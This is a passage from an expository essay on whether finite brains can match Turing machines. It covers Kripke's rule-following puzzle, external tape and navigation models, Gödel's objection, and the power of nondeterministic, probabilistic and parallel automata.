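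Some philosophers go much further and argue that because human competence matches that of a universal Turing machine, the brain must work like a digital computer, storing sentence-like strings of symbols and processing them by rule. Piccinini rejects this inference. He grants that people can follow any instructions they can memorise, on any data they can memorise, "until they run out of memory (which is usually pretty quickly)". But a machine could do this without digital symbols and without separating its memory from its processing components. Many different designs have the power of the same finite automaton, and he thinks only studying brains can show which design they have.

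### Kripke's objection

To describe someone's competence is to assume there is a fact about which unlimited rule they follow. Kripke argued in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* that nothing in a finite person determines which rule that is. His example was an invented operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has never added a number as large as 57, all their past answers fit quus as well as plus, so something other than those answers would have to make it true that they were adding.

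The natural reply is that they would say 125 if asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke pointed out that this only moves the problem to larger numbers. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so there is no answer they would give to a sum containing one. Infinitely many functions agree with addition on all the shorter sums. Imagining the person with a bigger brain and a longer life doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what a brain stuffed with extra matter would do, and its owner might go mad. Stipulating that the enlarged brain would still add correctly assumes that addition was the rule in the first place.

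Mistakes are another difficulty. Someone who regularly forgets to carry has a disposition to give wrong answers, and we call them wrong only because we already take the person to be adding. Kripke also rejected an appeal to simplicity. Addition is simpler than quus, which is a good reason to guess that people add, but he was asking what fact would make that guess true.

Describing the device as a finite automaton makes the problem more exact. The automaton's table fixes an answer for every input, however long, so it does determine a function with infinitely many inputs. For some tasks this is bound to be the wrong function. Adding needs only a carry, but no finite automaton can multiply numbers of every length:

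1. Feed the machine both numbers from right to left, one pair of digits at a time, and have it print one digit of the product at each step.
2. Ask it to multiply 1 followed by n zeros by itself. The answer is 1 followed by 2n zeros.
3. When the input runs out, the machine has printed n + 1 zeros. It must now print n − 1 more and then the 1, while reading nothing but blanks.
4. A machine with N states that reads only blanks returns to an earlier state within N steps. If n − 1 is at least N, it does so while it is still printing zeros, so it prints zeros for ever.

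If the table for the whole brain is a complete description, then nobody can multiply, and people instead compute some other function that agrees with multiplication for numbers up to a certain size. To claim that people really multiply, one has to find the rule for multiplication in a part of the brain, or in the brain together with something else.

### The brain as rule table and the world as tape

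Paper is an obvious candidate for that something else. A person multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by long multiplication takes one digit of the second number, multiplies the first number by it, writes down the row, adds it to a running total and moves on to the next digit. At any moment they need to remember only the digit they are multiplying by, a carry that never exceeds 8, and the stage they have reached. Ticks on the paper can mark their place. Multiplying two-hundred-digit numbers takes more paper and more time, but the person doesn't need to remember any more at once.

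Wells's doctoral thesis from the 1990s, *The External Tape Hypothesis*, makes this the model for thought in general, with the brain as the finite rule table of a Turing machine and selected parts of its surroundings as the tape. Wells starts from McCulloch and Pitts's remark that their nets match Turing machines once given a tape. He argues that if the brain is such a net, anyone who credits people with the power of a Turing machine has to say where the tape is. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, who compared minds with computers, had put the tape in the head and supposed that the senses print reports on it.

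Turing's own text gives Wells some support. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* points to a sentence near the start of the 1936 paper, where Turing justifies his definitions by the fact that human memory is necessarily limited. This would be odd if the tape stood for human memory, since the tape is the only part of the machine without a limit.

Wells gives the example of a pedestrian told to turn left at the first traffic lights. The pedestrian stays in one state, "looking for lights", and ignores the side streets until the lights trigger a change of state and direction, much as a symbol does when a Turing machine searches its tape for it. In a later book, reviewed in Times Higher Education's *Conjure a sheep out of thin air*, Wells gave the structures of the brain and the environment equal importance in explaining thought.

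Wells himself lists many weak points in the comparison. A tape's symbols stay unchanged until the machine returns to them, whereas objects in the world move and decay. A tape also has a finite alphabet, but an unlimited variety of things could serve as a "3", including a pattern of stones in the desert or a vapour trail. He suggests that people may perceive such things as combinations of a few simpler elements. The hardest objection for him is that people plan and deliberate with their eyes shut, when there is no tape in view. One of his answers is that the brain has so many states that its behaviour can depend on input from long before. He estimates that ten billion on-off neurons have about 10³⁰ states, which is far too low, so his answer is stronger than he made it. His other answer allows some internal symbols, which he admits weakens the hypothesis.

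Piccinini writes that people are equivalent in practice to finite automata unless an unbounded external memory aids them, "which is beside the point". He sets external memory aside because he is asking how the brain itself works. This is fair, but Wells's claim about the larger system of brain and notebook still stands. With an endless supply of paper, a person could multiply numbers of any length, which a brain alone cannot do. Real supplies of paper run out, so a person with a notebook is still a finite system, though with a much higher limit. Wells replies that anyone who credits people with the full power of a Turing machine has to imagine unlimited memory somewhere, and that it is easier to imagine it outside the skull, where there is more room.

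### Gödel and the growing mind

Gödel thought that the growth could happen inside the mind. In 1972 he wrote a note of three remarks and headed the third "A philosophical error in Turing's work". There he suggested that people might be able to use "mental procedures" to compute some things that no "mechanical procedure" can. Hodges (1998) recounts in *Turing's philosophical error?* that Gödel praised Turing's analysis but spent much of his career looking for gaps in it.

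Gödel objected to Turing's assumption that the number of states of mind is fixed and finite. He granted that the number is finite at each stage, but argued that it might grow towards infinity as the mind develops, because people come to understand abstract terms more precisely and take in new ones. No single finite table would then cover the whole development. His example was set theory, where mathematicians keep proposing stronger axioms about infinite sets, and the new axioms settle questions that the old ones left open.

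One reply is that Turing made the assumption only about a clerk working by rote, and a clerk whose understanding deepens during a calculation has stopped following the original method. Kleene answered Gödel along these lines in the 1980s, arguing that a method must be complete before anyone starts to apply it. This defends the Church–Turing thesis but doesn't address the claim that a developing mind could do more than a clerk.

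A second reply does answer Gödel's argument. A Turing machine that keeps writing also passes through ever more situations, so growth without limit doesn't by itself take the mind beyond Turing machines. If the mind develops by a computable rule, a Turing machine can keep the mind's current table on its tape, rewrite it as the rule requires, and so simulate the mind's development. Gödel's argument therefore requires a mind that develops by no computable rule yet still gives definite, correct answers. He admitted that nobody understood the growth of set theory well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure, let alone one that computes something no Turing machine can.

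The physical limit on how many states a brain can have, if it holds, also prevents that number from growing forever. Gödel would not have accepted this as an answer, because he did not believe that the mind was the brain.

### Computing by finding one's way

Recent work has looked for both the rule table and the tape in the brain's system for navigation. Many animals find their way with an allocentric map, which records places relative to landmarks rather than to the animal's own body. In *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal*, Piccinini (2026) gives three proofs that an idealised system of this kind can compute everything a Turing machine can. He credits Wells's work as a possible inspiration.

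The first proof uses two movable markers, one on an east–west line and one on a north–south line. Each marker's distance from the origin stands for a number. The machine can take a step, test whether it is at the origin or at a marker, and push a marker one place, but only when standing on it. To add one to 2, the machine walks two places east, testing for the marker as it goes. It then pushes the marker to 3 and walks back until it finds the origin. This takes 11 operations, and adding one to m takes 4m + 3.

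The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had shown that two numbers can replace a tape. The tape to the left of the head can stand for one number, a, and the tape to the right for another, b. A third number, c, is used for scratch work. One marker's distance from the origin records all three as the single number 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, and the second marker helps with the multiplying and dividing that change them. With ten binary digits to the left of the head, a can be as large as 1,023, and the first marker may have to stand more than 10³⁰⁷ steps from the origin. The input also has to be in coded form, since a two-number machine given a plain number a cannot compute 2^a.

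The second proof is far more efficient. The machine can leave labels at landmarks along a path, so the path works exactly like a tape. In the third proof, the machine has no such path and finds its way by landmarks of four types, which stand in two rows. The type of each landmark shows the direction of the next and previous ones. Going forward, the machine moves north, east, south and east, then repeats. It simulates a Turing machine step for step, using only what it finds at its present location.

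Piccinini calls the results on their own mathematically unsurprising, and they are close to earlier work on machines that move around graphs. He assumes that the machine has an unlimited map, landmarks it never confuses, perfect storage, exact movement and journeys of any length. He warns against attributing any of these assumptions to real animals. With a limited map, the same machine is a finite automaton.

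He uses the proofs to answer critics who hold that a navigation system is too weak for reasoning unless a separate symbol-processing system supports it. Their argument now fails as a claim about power. But any finite rule table becomes a Turing machine once it has an unlimited row of places to write on, so the proofs do little to explain what makes navigation special. Experiments still have to settle whether people reason with their maps. Piccinini also allows paper and diagrams to supply part of the map, which is close to Wells's view. This does not contradict Piccinini's remark of the year before, which concerned the brain alone.

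### A memory made of cycles

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) begin with a question close to Kripke's: what determines how a child who has added only small numbers goes on to add large ones? They answer that it depends on what a learner takes into account when deciding what to do next.

Suppose two learners hear a string of symbols and must repeat it backwards. The first stores each symbol under its position in the string. If it has practised only on strings of up to 40 symbols, its training doesn't determine what it does at position 41. The second learner moves a counter up one step for each symbol it hears. For each symbol of its answer, it recalls the symbol it heard when the counter last had its current value, repeats that symbol, and moves the counter down one step. It follows the same steps whatever the counter's value is. For strings of 0s and 1s, there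 are only eight possible situations, depending on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it hears and which symbol it finds. It encounters all eight on strings of length two, so a string of length 500 contains no new ones.

He and Wu use "coordinate" for a quantity, such as a position, that keeps taking new values as the input gets longer. They use "coincidence" for whether two things match, which has the same two possible values at any input length. They prove that for every learner that uses a coordinate, there is another that behaves identically throughout training but differently on some longer input. If a learner uses only coincidences and has a fixed number of internal states, there is some length for which correct answers on all inputs up to that length guarantee correct answers on every input its memory can hold.

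The counter in He and Wu's model is a set of rings that turn together, one position at a time. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions return to the same combination only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 moves, so 28 units can represent 2,310 different moments. They identify the rings with grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In their model, place cells, which typically fire at one location, detect when the rings return to an earlier combination. The hippocampus stores what happened at each combination, and the prefrontal cortex turns the rings without access to their positions.

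Their range theorem describes what happens when the rings return to their starting positions. Let L be the product of the ring sizes. Let the span of an input be the largest number of ring moves between a moment the machine searches for and any stored moment it might mistakenly match to it.

- If the span is less than L, the machine does exactly what the same rules would do with a counter that never repeated.
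- If the machine ever departs from that behaviour, the span has already reached L, and the first departure is a search that returns a record from a wrong moment, some multiple of L away.

Reversing a string of n symbols has a span of n − 1. If the symbols are random 0s and 1s and n is greater than L, the first L answers are right and the rest are right half the time by chance, so the score is (L + (n − L)/2)/n. A machine with L = 60 should score 75% on strings of 120 symbols. In simulations with several sets of rings, the scores differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average.

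He and Wu built the memory by hand and trained only the controller, a small neural network that turns the rings and selects the answers. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, it solved nine of fifteen standard tasks at lengths up to 500. No LSTM or Transformer (two common kinds of neural network) did this on five of the nine, including reversal and binary addition. The comparison is a little uneven, because the earlier networks that solved those five also had a stack or a tape. For reversal, training on strings of at most five symbols was enough. They then replaced the rings with larger ones, of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 positions, and without further training the machines reversed strings of a million symbols with no errors.

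Kripke thought nobody could describe this experiment without begging the question. Here someone enlarged the memory without changing the rule, and the machine carried on in the same way. With its original rings, the machine is a finite automaton. To reverse every string of up to 2,310 binary digits, it needs at least 2^2310 states, a number with 696 digits, because it must store the string it received. Its rule covers eight situations. The description "a reversing machine with limited memory" is shorter than a list of its states, and also correctly predicts what the machine does with more memory. Chomsky's description of speakers would be right in the same sense if their brains separated rule from memory in a similar way.

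It is still an incomplete answer to Kripke. The guarantee depends on how many internal states the controller has. He and Wu show that a controller with spare states can use them to count to some limit and then start giving wrong answers, a fault that training on short examples never exposes. In their experiments, machines trained on sums of up to ten symbols developed a similar fault. They learned a form of quus that gave the right answers on the sums they had met and went wrong on longer ones. With sums of up to twenty symbols the fault almost disappeared, and the machines got at least 99.2% of sums of two hundred-bit numbers exactly right. The theory also explains only how a learner will go on, and a machine that had learned quus would go on just as steadily. Kripke wanted to know what makes one way of going on correct.

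The evidence about real brains is indirect. He and Wu ran their trained machines on simulated neurons and got the same outputs, and they argue that the theory fits many published recordings from rats, bats and other animals, but they did no experiments on animals or people themselves. The larger set of rings needs just 83 units, but these only label the moments, and reversing a million symbols also requires a million stored records. Most people can repeat only a handful of digits backwards, so if the brain has such a system, something other than the range of its rings must usually set the limit. The theory makes testable predictions. During rest, place cells often replay the sequence in which they fired on an earlier journey. If the grid cells' activity stayed fixed during such a replay, He and Wu accept that they would have identified the wrong cells.

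## 1956 onwards: Machines and neurons that act partly by chance

Every machine described so far does exactly one thing in a given situation. Neurons are less predictable, since a signal that gets a response at a synapse may get none the next time. Theorists have relaxed this restriction on machines in two ways, and the word "nondeterminism" is used loosely for both. In the strict sense, a nondeterministic machine has rules that allow several next steps without assigning them probabilities, whereas a probabilistic machine chooses its next step at random.

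Nondeterministic machines differ greatly from machines that choose at random. Suppose a lock opens with a code of twenty binary digits, and a nondeterministic machine may write either digit at each of twenty steps before trying the code. It succeeds by definition, because one of its possible runs opens the lock. A machine that picks each digit by tossing a fair coin opens the lock about once in a million attempts.

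### Rules that permit several next steps

Turing set aside his choice machines in 1936 except for one use, finding every provable formula of first-order logic. The natural design is a machine that stops at each choice in a proof until an operator decides how to go on. In a footnote, Turing showed how to do without the operator. If every choice is between 0 and 1, a list of choices with a 1 written in front is a binary number. The choices 0, 1 become 101, or five, and the choices 0, 0, 1 become 1001, or nine. An automatic machine can count 1, 2, 3 and so on, carry out the proof that each number describes, and eventually reach every proof.

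In 1959, Rabin and Scott also removed the operator, by changing what counts as an answer. The table of their nondeterministic automaton gives a set of permitted next states, which may be empty. The automaton accepts a string if at least one sequence of permitted states ends in a "yes" state, however many others fail. They warned that this was "not a probabilistic machine". The automaton is a compact way to describe a set of strings, and nobody has to build a device that always chooses correctly.

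For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs only four states to recognise the strings whose third symbol from the end is 1. It can stay in "waiting" whatever it reads, but on reading a 1 it can move to "first" instead. The next symbol, whatever it is, takes it to "second", and the one after that takes it to "third", which is the "yes" state and has no moves out of it. A run succeeds if it leaves "waiting" on a 1 that is third from the end.

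An ordinary automaton can do the same job by keeping track of every state the nondeterministic one could be in. On the string 01011 this gives:

| Read so far | Possible states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | waiting | no |
| 01 | waiting, first | no |
| 010 | waiting, second | no |
| 0101 | waiting, first, third | yes |
| 01011 | waiting, first, second | no |

Each set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in becomes a single state of a new, deterministic automaton, whose next state depends only on its present state and the symbol read. If the original has n states, the new one has at most 2ⁿ, so it is still finite. Rabin and Scott proved that this "subset construction" always works, so nondeterminism doesn't let finite automata recognise anything new.

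Nondeterminism can greatly reduce the number of states needed, though. To recognize strings of 0s and 1s with a 1 in the twentieth position from the end, a nondeterministic automaton can use 21 states, while a deterministic one needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The deterministic automaton has to store the last twenty symbols exactly, because any two different sequences of twenty will require different answers after some number of further symbols.

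A nondeterministic Turing machine also has a tape, so it could reach an unlimited number of situations. But only finitely many are possible at any given step, so an ordinary Turing machine can list them all. It writes down the starting situation, replaces it with every situation that one step can lead to, then does the same for each of those, and accepts as soon as it finds an accepting one. It must go level by level because, if it followed one run to the end before trying the next, it could get stuck in a run that never stops and miss an accepting one.

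Ordinary Turing machines can therefore recognise everything that nondeterministic ones can, but the simulation is slow. With two options at each step, there can be 2⁵⁰ runs after fifty steps, about a thousand million million. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is roughly whether a cleverer method can always avoid this exponential slowdown. The simulation also requires a finite number of options at each step, and a later dispute about concurrent processes concerns what happens when there are infinitely many.

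### A fair coin adds no functions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing returned to machines with loose rules, this time adding chance. He described a digital computer "with a random element", which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He noted that some people credited such machines with free will, though he would not use the phrase himself.

In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine with a fair coin can compute only what an ordinary Turing machine can. Their paper appeared in the same volume as Kleene's theorem about nerve nets.

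The argument is a majority vote. Suppose that, for every input x, a machine with a coin prints the right value f(x) with a probability above one half. Let it toss the coin at every step and ignore the tosses it doesn't need, so that t steps use t tosses. An ordinary Turing machine can then find f(x) as follows:

1. Start with t = 1.
2. Simulate t steps of the machine on x for each of the 2ᵗ possible sequences of tosses.
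3. If more than half of these 2ᵗ runs have stopped with the same output, print that output and stop.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to t and go back to step 2.

Suppose a machine prints 7 if either of its first two tosses is heads, and 3 otherwise. With t = 1, one of the two possible runs has printed 7, which is not a majority. With t = 2, three of the four possible runs have printed 7, so the vote ends with a majority for 7.

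The procedure must stop because the share of runs that have printed f(x) never falls as t grows, and it approaches the probability of f(x), which is above one half. It can't stop with a wrong answer, because two outputs can't both have more than half the probability. The simulation uses the same branching list of runs as before, but counts them instead of looking for one that accepts.

The 1956 paper examines which infinite sets a machine can list, according to Phillips's study-group slides, *Computability and Probabilistic machines*. A function is treated as a set of pairs, each an input with its value. The paper considers two standards of success. Under the first, the machine must print each item in the set with a probability above one half, and every other item with a probability of at most one half. Under the second, it must produce exactly the right set with some probability above zero.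 The two standards allow the same sets.

Even a machine that succeeds only one time in a thousand can compute nothing that an ordinary machine can't. The successful sequences of tosses can't be spread perfectly evenly among the failures, so some finite opening sequence of tosses, perhaps a very long one, must be followed by success more than half the time. An ordinary machine can have that opening built into its table and take a majority vote over the possible continuations. Nobody may know what the opening is, but the theorem only needs such a machine to exist.

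Phillips ends by objecting that the results "seem to me to be nonsense", since a fair coin tossed forever almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence. He is right about the coin. The computable sequences can be put in a numbered list because the Turing machines that print them can. The probability that the tosses match any particular sequence on the list is zero, and adding these probabilities gives zero for the whole list.

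The theorem still holds because producing some uncomputable sequence is different from computing a particular one. A device that computes a function must give the same correct value every time, but a coin produces a new sequence on each run, so its tenth digit today is unrelated to its tenth digit tomorrow. The 1956 theorem implies that a machine with a fair coin has probability zero of producing any given uncomputable sequence.

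Chance may still be useful, since the 1956 paper explicitly leaves speed out of account. Turing thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element, because random search needs no record of what it has already tried, and a systematic search may begin in a large region with no solutions. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Systematic search does better on this problem, because the only such number is 81, which counting up from 51 finds on the 31st try, while picking at random takes about 150 tries on average. Turing favoured random search for learning because a learner usually has many satisfactory solutions to find.

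### Coins with an uncomputable bias

The theorem also holds for a biased coin if the probability of heads is a computable number, because the vote can weight each run by its probability. It fails if the probability is uncomputable. Ord and Kieu give an example in *Using Biased Coins as Oracles*. Number all pairs of a program and an input, and let p be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program stops on its input and 0 if it doesn't. A machine with a coin that lands heads with probability p can estimate p from the proportion of heads, read off the digits, and so decide the halting problem with as small a chance of error as required.

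Reading the digits is extremely slow, because each further digit takes about four times as many tosses. In N tosses, the number of heads typically differs from its expected value by up to about √N/2, so the proportion of heads is off by up to about 1/(2√N). The nth binary digit is worth 2⁻ⁿ, and bringing the error below that takes at least about 4ⁿ/4 tosses.

Ord and Kieu make this exact with Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often an average strays far from its expected value. The chance that the proportion is off by 2⁻ᵏ or more is at most 4ᵏ/(4N). Keeping this chance down to 2⁻ʲ therefore takes at most 2^(j + 2k − 2) tosses. With j = 7, which allows an error less than 1% of the time, and a thousand tosses a second, the bill looks like this:

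| Accuracy wanted | Tosses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 9 hours |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 years |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 billion years |

These figures are upper bounds, but in general no other way of using the tosses can do much better. If two coins have biases near one half that differ by 2⁻ⁿ, their expected numbers of heads after N tosses differ by N/2ⁿ. The random spread is √N/2, so the difference stands out only when N reaches the order of 4ⁿ.

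Even an accurate estimate may not determine the digit. If the estimate is 0.01111111 in binary, the true value could lie just above or just below 0.1, so none of its digits is certain. Ord and Kieu's method keeps tossing until both a 0 and a 1 have turned up beyond the digit it wants, so a long run of equal digits can delay it for a very long time. The number's designer could prevent long runs by writing each answer as 01 or 10 instead of a single digit. The nth answer would then take something like 16ⁿ tosses.

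A coin's exact bias can encode infinitely many bits, but they can be learned only by tossing the coin. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) also points out this weakness. A trillion tosses reveal about twenty bits.

Ord and Kieu show that a single, infinitely precise coin can be replaced by a series of coins, each with an ordinary fraction as its bias, if the biases approach p quickly enough. Coins picked at random from a distribution whose average is uncomputable also work. In both cases, the uncomputable number must still be present in whatever supplies the coins.

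Almost all real numbers are uncomputable. If physical coins had biases that were exact real numbers and never changed, a machine could use nearly any coin to compute the digits of that coin's bias, which no Turing machine can do. This would be hypercomputation in the strict sense, which is awkward for anyone who wants to dismiss the idea. But it would be useless, because a bias picked at random would almost certainly not encode the halting problem, and no finite number of tosses could show that the bias was uncomputable.

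### Chance in a machine with fixed memory

A brain has limited memory, so the more relevant question is what chance adds to a finite automaton. In *Probabilistic Automata*, Rabin (1963) gave each pair of state and symbol a list of probabilities for the next state. The automaton reads its string once, and the string counts as accepted if the probability of ending in a "yes" state is above a chosen cut-point.

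On this definition, two states are enough to go beyond the regular languages. In Rabin's example, reading a 0 halves the probability of being in the "yes" state, and reading a 1 halves it and then adds one half. If the probability starts at 0, reading 110 changes it to 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8. In binary, 3/8 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the string written backwards. The same holds for every string, so each cut-point between 0 and 1 picks out a different set of strings. The finite automata can all be put in a numbered list but the cut-points cannot, so some of these sets are not regular.

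But nobody could use such a machine to get answers. If a string's probability is extremely close to the cut-point, an observer has to run the machine an enormous number of times to see which side the probability is on, and can't tell in advance how many. Rabin therefore required every string's probability to differ from the cut-point by at least some fixed amount δ. With this condition, which later writers call bounded error, the machine loses its extra power and recognises only regular languages.

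His proof treats the machine's probabilities of being in each of its n states as the coordinates of a point. If two strings need different answers when the same symbols follow, their final probabilities of "yes" must differ by at least 2δ. Reading the same symbols can't move two points farther apart, so the points for the two strings must already have been at least 2δ apart, adding up the differences in all the coordinates. Because the coordinates are probabilities, only a limited number of points can be that far apart, and an ordinary automaton needs one state for each. If the machine has one "yes" state, (1 + 1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹ states are enough. For ten states and an error of at most one in four, that is 5⁹, or 1,953,125.

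Chance can also make a finite machine weaker. Rabin considered automata in which every transition has some probability above zero, as it might in a circuit whose parts can all fail. With a gap around the cut-point, these recognise only sets in which the answer depends on a fixed number of the most recent symbols. They can't even tell whether the number of b's so far is even. A two-state machine for that task which slips into the wrong state 1% of the time is right 57% of the time after a hundred symbols, and after three hundred it does hardly better than guessing. Rabin concluded that anyone building circuits from unreliable parts must rule out some transitions altogether, or else treat them as breakdowns. (Noise has a similar effect on networks of neurons with continuous values.)

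All these automata read their input once. Rereading adds nothing for a machine without chance, as Rabin and Scott had shown, and chance adds nothing without rereading, so one might expect the two together to add nothing either. In 1981 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that they do. His automaton recognises strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the standard example of what fixed memory cannot do. Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, gives a version of it:

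1. Check that the string consists of a's followed by b's, and that the two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000. If not, reject it.
2. Go through the string, tossing a fair coin for every symbol. If all the tosses for the a's are heads, the a's win. If all the tosses for the b's are heads, the b's win.
3. If exactly one side has won, add a point to its score. Then go back to step 2, until one side has 100 points.
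4. If the other side has no points, reject the string. Otherwise, accept it.

When the numbers are equal, each point is equally likely to go to either side, and the chance that the same side takes the first hundred is 2⁻⁹⁹. Unequal numbers that pass the remainder check differ by at least 1,000. The side with fewer symbols is then at least about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to get each point, so the other side almost certainly has none when the race ends. The machine only has to store a remainder, two small scores and which tosses have failed so far, and none of these grows with the string.

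They do it very slowly. With fifty a's and fifty b's, the a's win about once in 2⁵⁰ passes, and the race takes about 10¹⁷ passes on average. At a billion symbols a second, that would take over three hundred years. An ordinary finite automaton built for strings of up to fifty a's needs only 102 states and answers after a hundred steps. Freivalds's machine is better only in that the same table works for every length.

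Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1990 that this delay is unavoidable. If such a machine's average running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, it recognises only regular languages. They also showed that it can't recognise palindromes however long it runs, though a Turing machine can do so easily. A finite device that can flip a coin and reread its input is therefore between a finite automaton and a Turing machine in power. A person can reread a page as often as this requires, but usually can't replay speech.

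Rabin and Scott had shown that whether an ordinary finite automaton accepts anything can be settled by a finite number of tests. Lipton and Anne Condon proved that no such method exists for one-way probabilistic automata. Even if an automaton is guaranteed either to accept some string with probability above 2/3 or to accept every string with probability below 1/3, no Turing machine can always tell which. The proof uses inputs that claim to be the complete record of a Turing machine's run, repeated many times. The automaton can use its coin to check that each step follows from the one before, so asking whether any input passes the check amounts to asking whether the run ever stops. The automaton does nothing uncomputable when it checks a record, although whether a valid record exists is undecidable.

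### How random neurons are

Randomness in neurons begins with ion channels, the protein pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in frog muscle. It switched on and off abruptly, at irregular moments, in steps of a few trillionths of an ampere. A large cell has so many channels that these fluctuations mostly average out, but a very thin fibre has too few for that. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that in nerve fibres thinner than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, chance openings would set off so many false impulses that the fibre could hardly carry a signal.

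Synapses are far less reliable. Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported in 1994 that at individual synapses in slices of hippocampus, more than half of the arriving impulses produced no response. They checked whether impulses had failed to start or died out on the way, and whether the slices were too cold. None of these explained much of the failure, which left unreliable release of transmitter as the main cause.

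The part of the neuron that generates impulses can be remarkably precise by comparison. In a study published in 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into cells from rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the impulses increasingly differed between trials. When it fluctuated as natural input does, the cells could repeat their impulses to within a millisecond. Irregular firing may therefore reflect irregular input, so it is not good evidence of noise inside the cell.

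Brains can also reduce the effects of noise by using many components for one job. If a hundred independent synapses each respond to a signal 30% of the time, typically about 25 to 35 of them will respond. In 1956 John von Neumann worked out a general scheme of this kind, which runs several unreliable copies of a circuit and uses the majority output. If three copies each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, provided that the component that finds the majority is reliable. Von Neumann's scheme also allowed for errors in that component.

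These measurements show that any realistic model of a neuron needs probabilities, but they can't show that neurons compute anything a Turing machine cannot, partly because nobody can tell chance from a complicated rule by the results alone. Turing made this point in 1950, noting that a machine that took its "random" choices from the digits of π would normally look the same from outside as one that chose by chance. Any finite record of a synapse's successes and failures fits some computable rule, however irregular it looks.

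Even if transmitter release really is a matter of pure chance, the 1956 theorem implies that it doesn't let the brain compute any more functions, as long as the probabilities are computable. This is a problem for arguments that, like the neuroscientist Anil Seth's, point to random processes as something that brains have and Turing machines lack. The difference is real, but the brain would need an uncomputable probability to compute more functions. Experiments can't detect one, because a measured value such as "30%, give or take 2%" covers infinitely many computable numbers and infinitely many uncomputable ones.

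A synapse would also make a very poor biased coin. At one signal a second, and with the error rate used in the table above, estimating its probability of release to ten binary digits could take more than a year. The probability would have to stay constant throughout, but in real synapses it can change from one signal to the next.

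## 1972–1999: Many parts working at the same time

A person can have a toothache, wonder what time it is and want a coffee, all at once. A Turing machine, like a finite automaton, is in exactly one of its states at any moment. In the 1960s Putnam had proposed that mental states are states in a machine table that describes the person, so being in pain would mean being in one particular state of that table. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) argued against this, partly because the table has no place for simultaneous states. What people do may depend on what they are feeling and thinking at the same moment, but a table only shows how one state follows another. Block and Fodor concluded that any automaton model of a person should be a set of automata that run in parallel and communicate.

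### One joint state for many parts

This is an objection to a way of describing minds, and it doesn't imply that parallel automata can compute more. Block and Fodor themselves remarked that there is a method for turning any set of parallel automata into a single equivalent one. The single automaton's states are the joint states of the set, also called product states. Suppose two units, A and B, are each on or off, and each copies the other at every step. The pair has four joint states:

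| A and B now | A and B next |
|---|---|
| off, off | off, off |
| off, on | on, off |
| on, off | off, on |
| on, on | on, on |

Ten such units, like a net of ten on-off neurons, have 1,024 joint states. The set is always in exactly one of them, and that state determines which units are on. Units 3 and 7 are each on in 512 of the joint states, and both are on in 256. A machine in a single joint state can therefore have many properties at once, and so could a person. Block and Fodor allowed for this by distinguishing the states listed in a machine's table from its "computational states", which include anything definable in terms of table states, inputs and outputs. They objected only to matching each mental state with one state in the table.

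From any starting state and with any input, the joint automaton produces the same outputs as the network at the same steps, but it loses the division into parts. If each of the ten units receives signals from two others, each unit's table has four rows, so forty rows describe the whole network. The joint table has 1,024. Adding an eleventh unit adds four rows to the separate tables but doubles the length of the joint table. For 300 units, the joint table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

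Numbering the joint states from 1 to 1,024 also doesn't show which of them are alike, such as two that differ only in unit 3. Block and Fodor similarly objected that a list of states cannot show that believing that it is cold is somehow part of believing that it is cold and wet. A table also draws distinctions that are too fine for psychology. Two table states count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states, so if one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another to say "darn", their pains would be of different types.

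Some philosophers think the division into parts is essential to what a system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physical computation describes David Chalmers's requirement that a physical system have a separate component for each component in the formal description. By this standard, a device with 1,024 unstructured states doesn't implement the ten-unit network, although both give the same outputs and therefore compute the same function.

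### One processor doing the work of many

A practical simulation keeps the units separate and deals with them one at a time. For units that all change in lockstep, like the neurons in McCulloch and Pitts's nets, it works like this:

1. Write the present state of every unit in an "old" row.
2. Go to the first unit. Find the states of the units that send it signals in the old row, apply its rule, and write the result in a "new" row.
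3. Do the same for every other unit, always reading from the old row.
4. When the new row is complete, copy it over the old one and begin the next step.

The processor needs the second row because the units are supposed to change at the same time. If A is on and B is off, they should swap states. With only one row, the processor would switch A off first, and B would then copy A's new state, leaving both off.

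A computer that can look up any unit directly needs nT updates to simulate n units for T steps. A one-tape Turing machine also has to travel between units that may be n squares apart, so each simulated step can take a fixed multiple of n² moves. Suppose, very crudely, that each of a brain's 86 billion neurons updates once every millisecond. A processor that handled a billion updates a second would need almost a day to simulate one second of activity. If each of the 4.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the middle estimate took a separate operation per update, the processor would need nearly 14 years.

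The slowdown doesn't change the results. It limits what a machine can do only if the task itself requires many operations within a single step. *The Myth of Universal Computation* (Akl, 2005) concludes from such tasks that no computer is universal.

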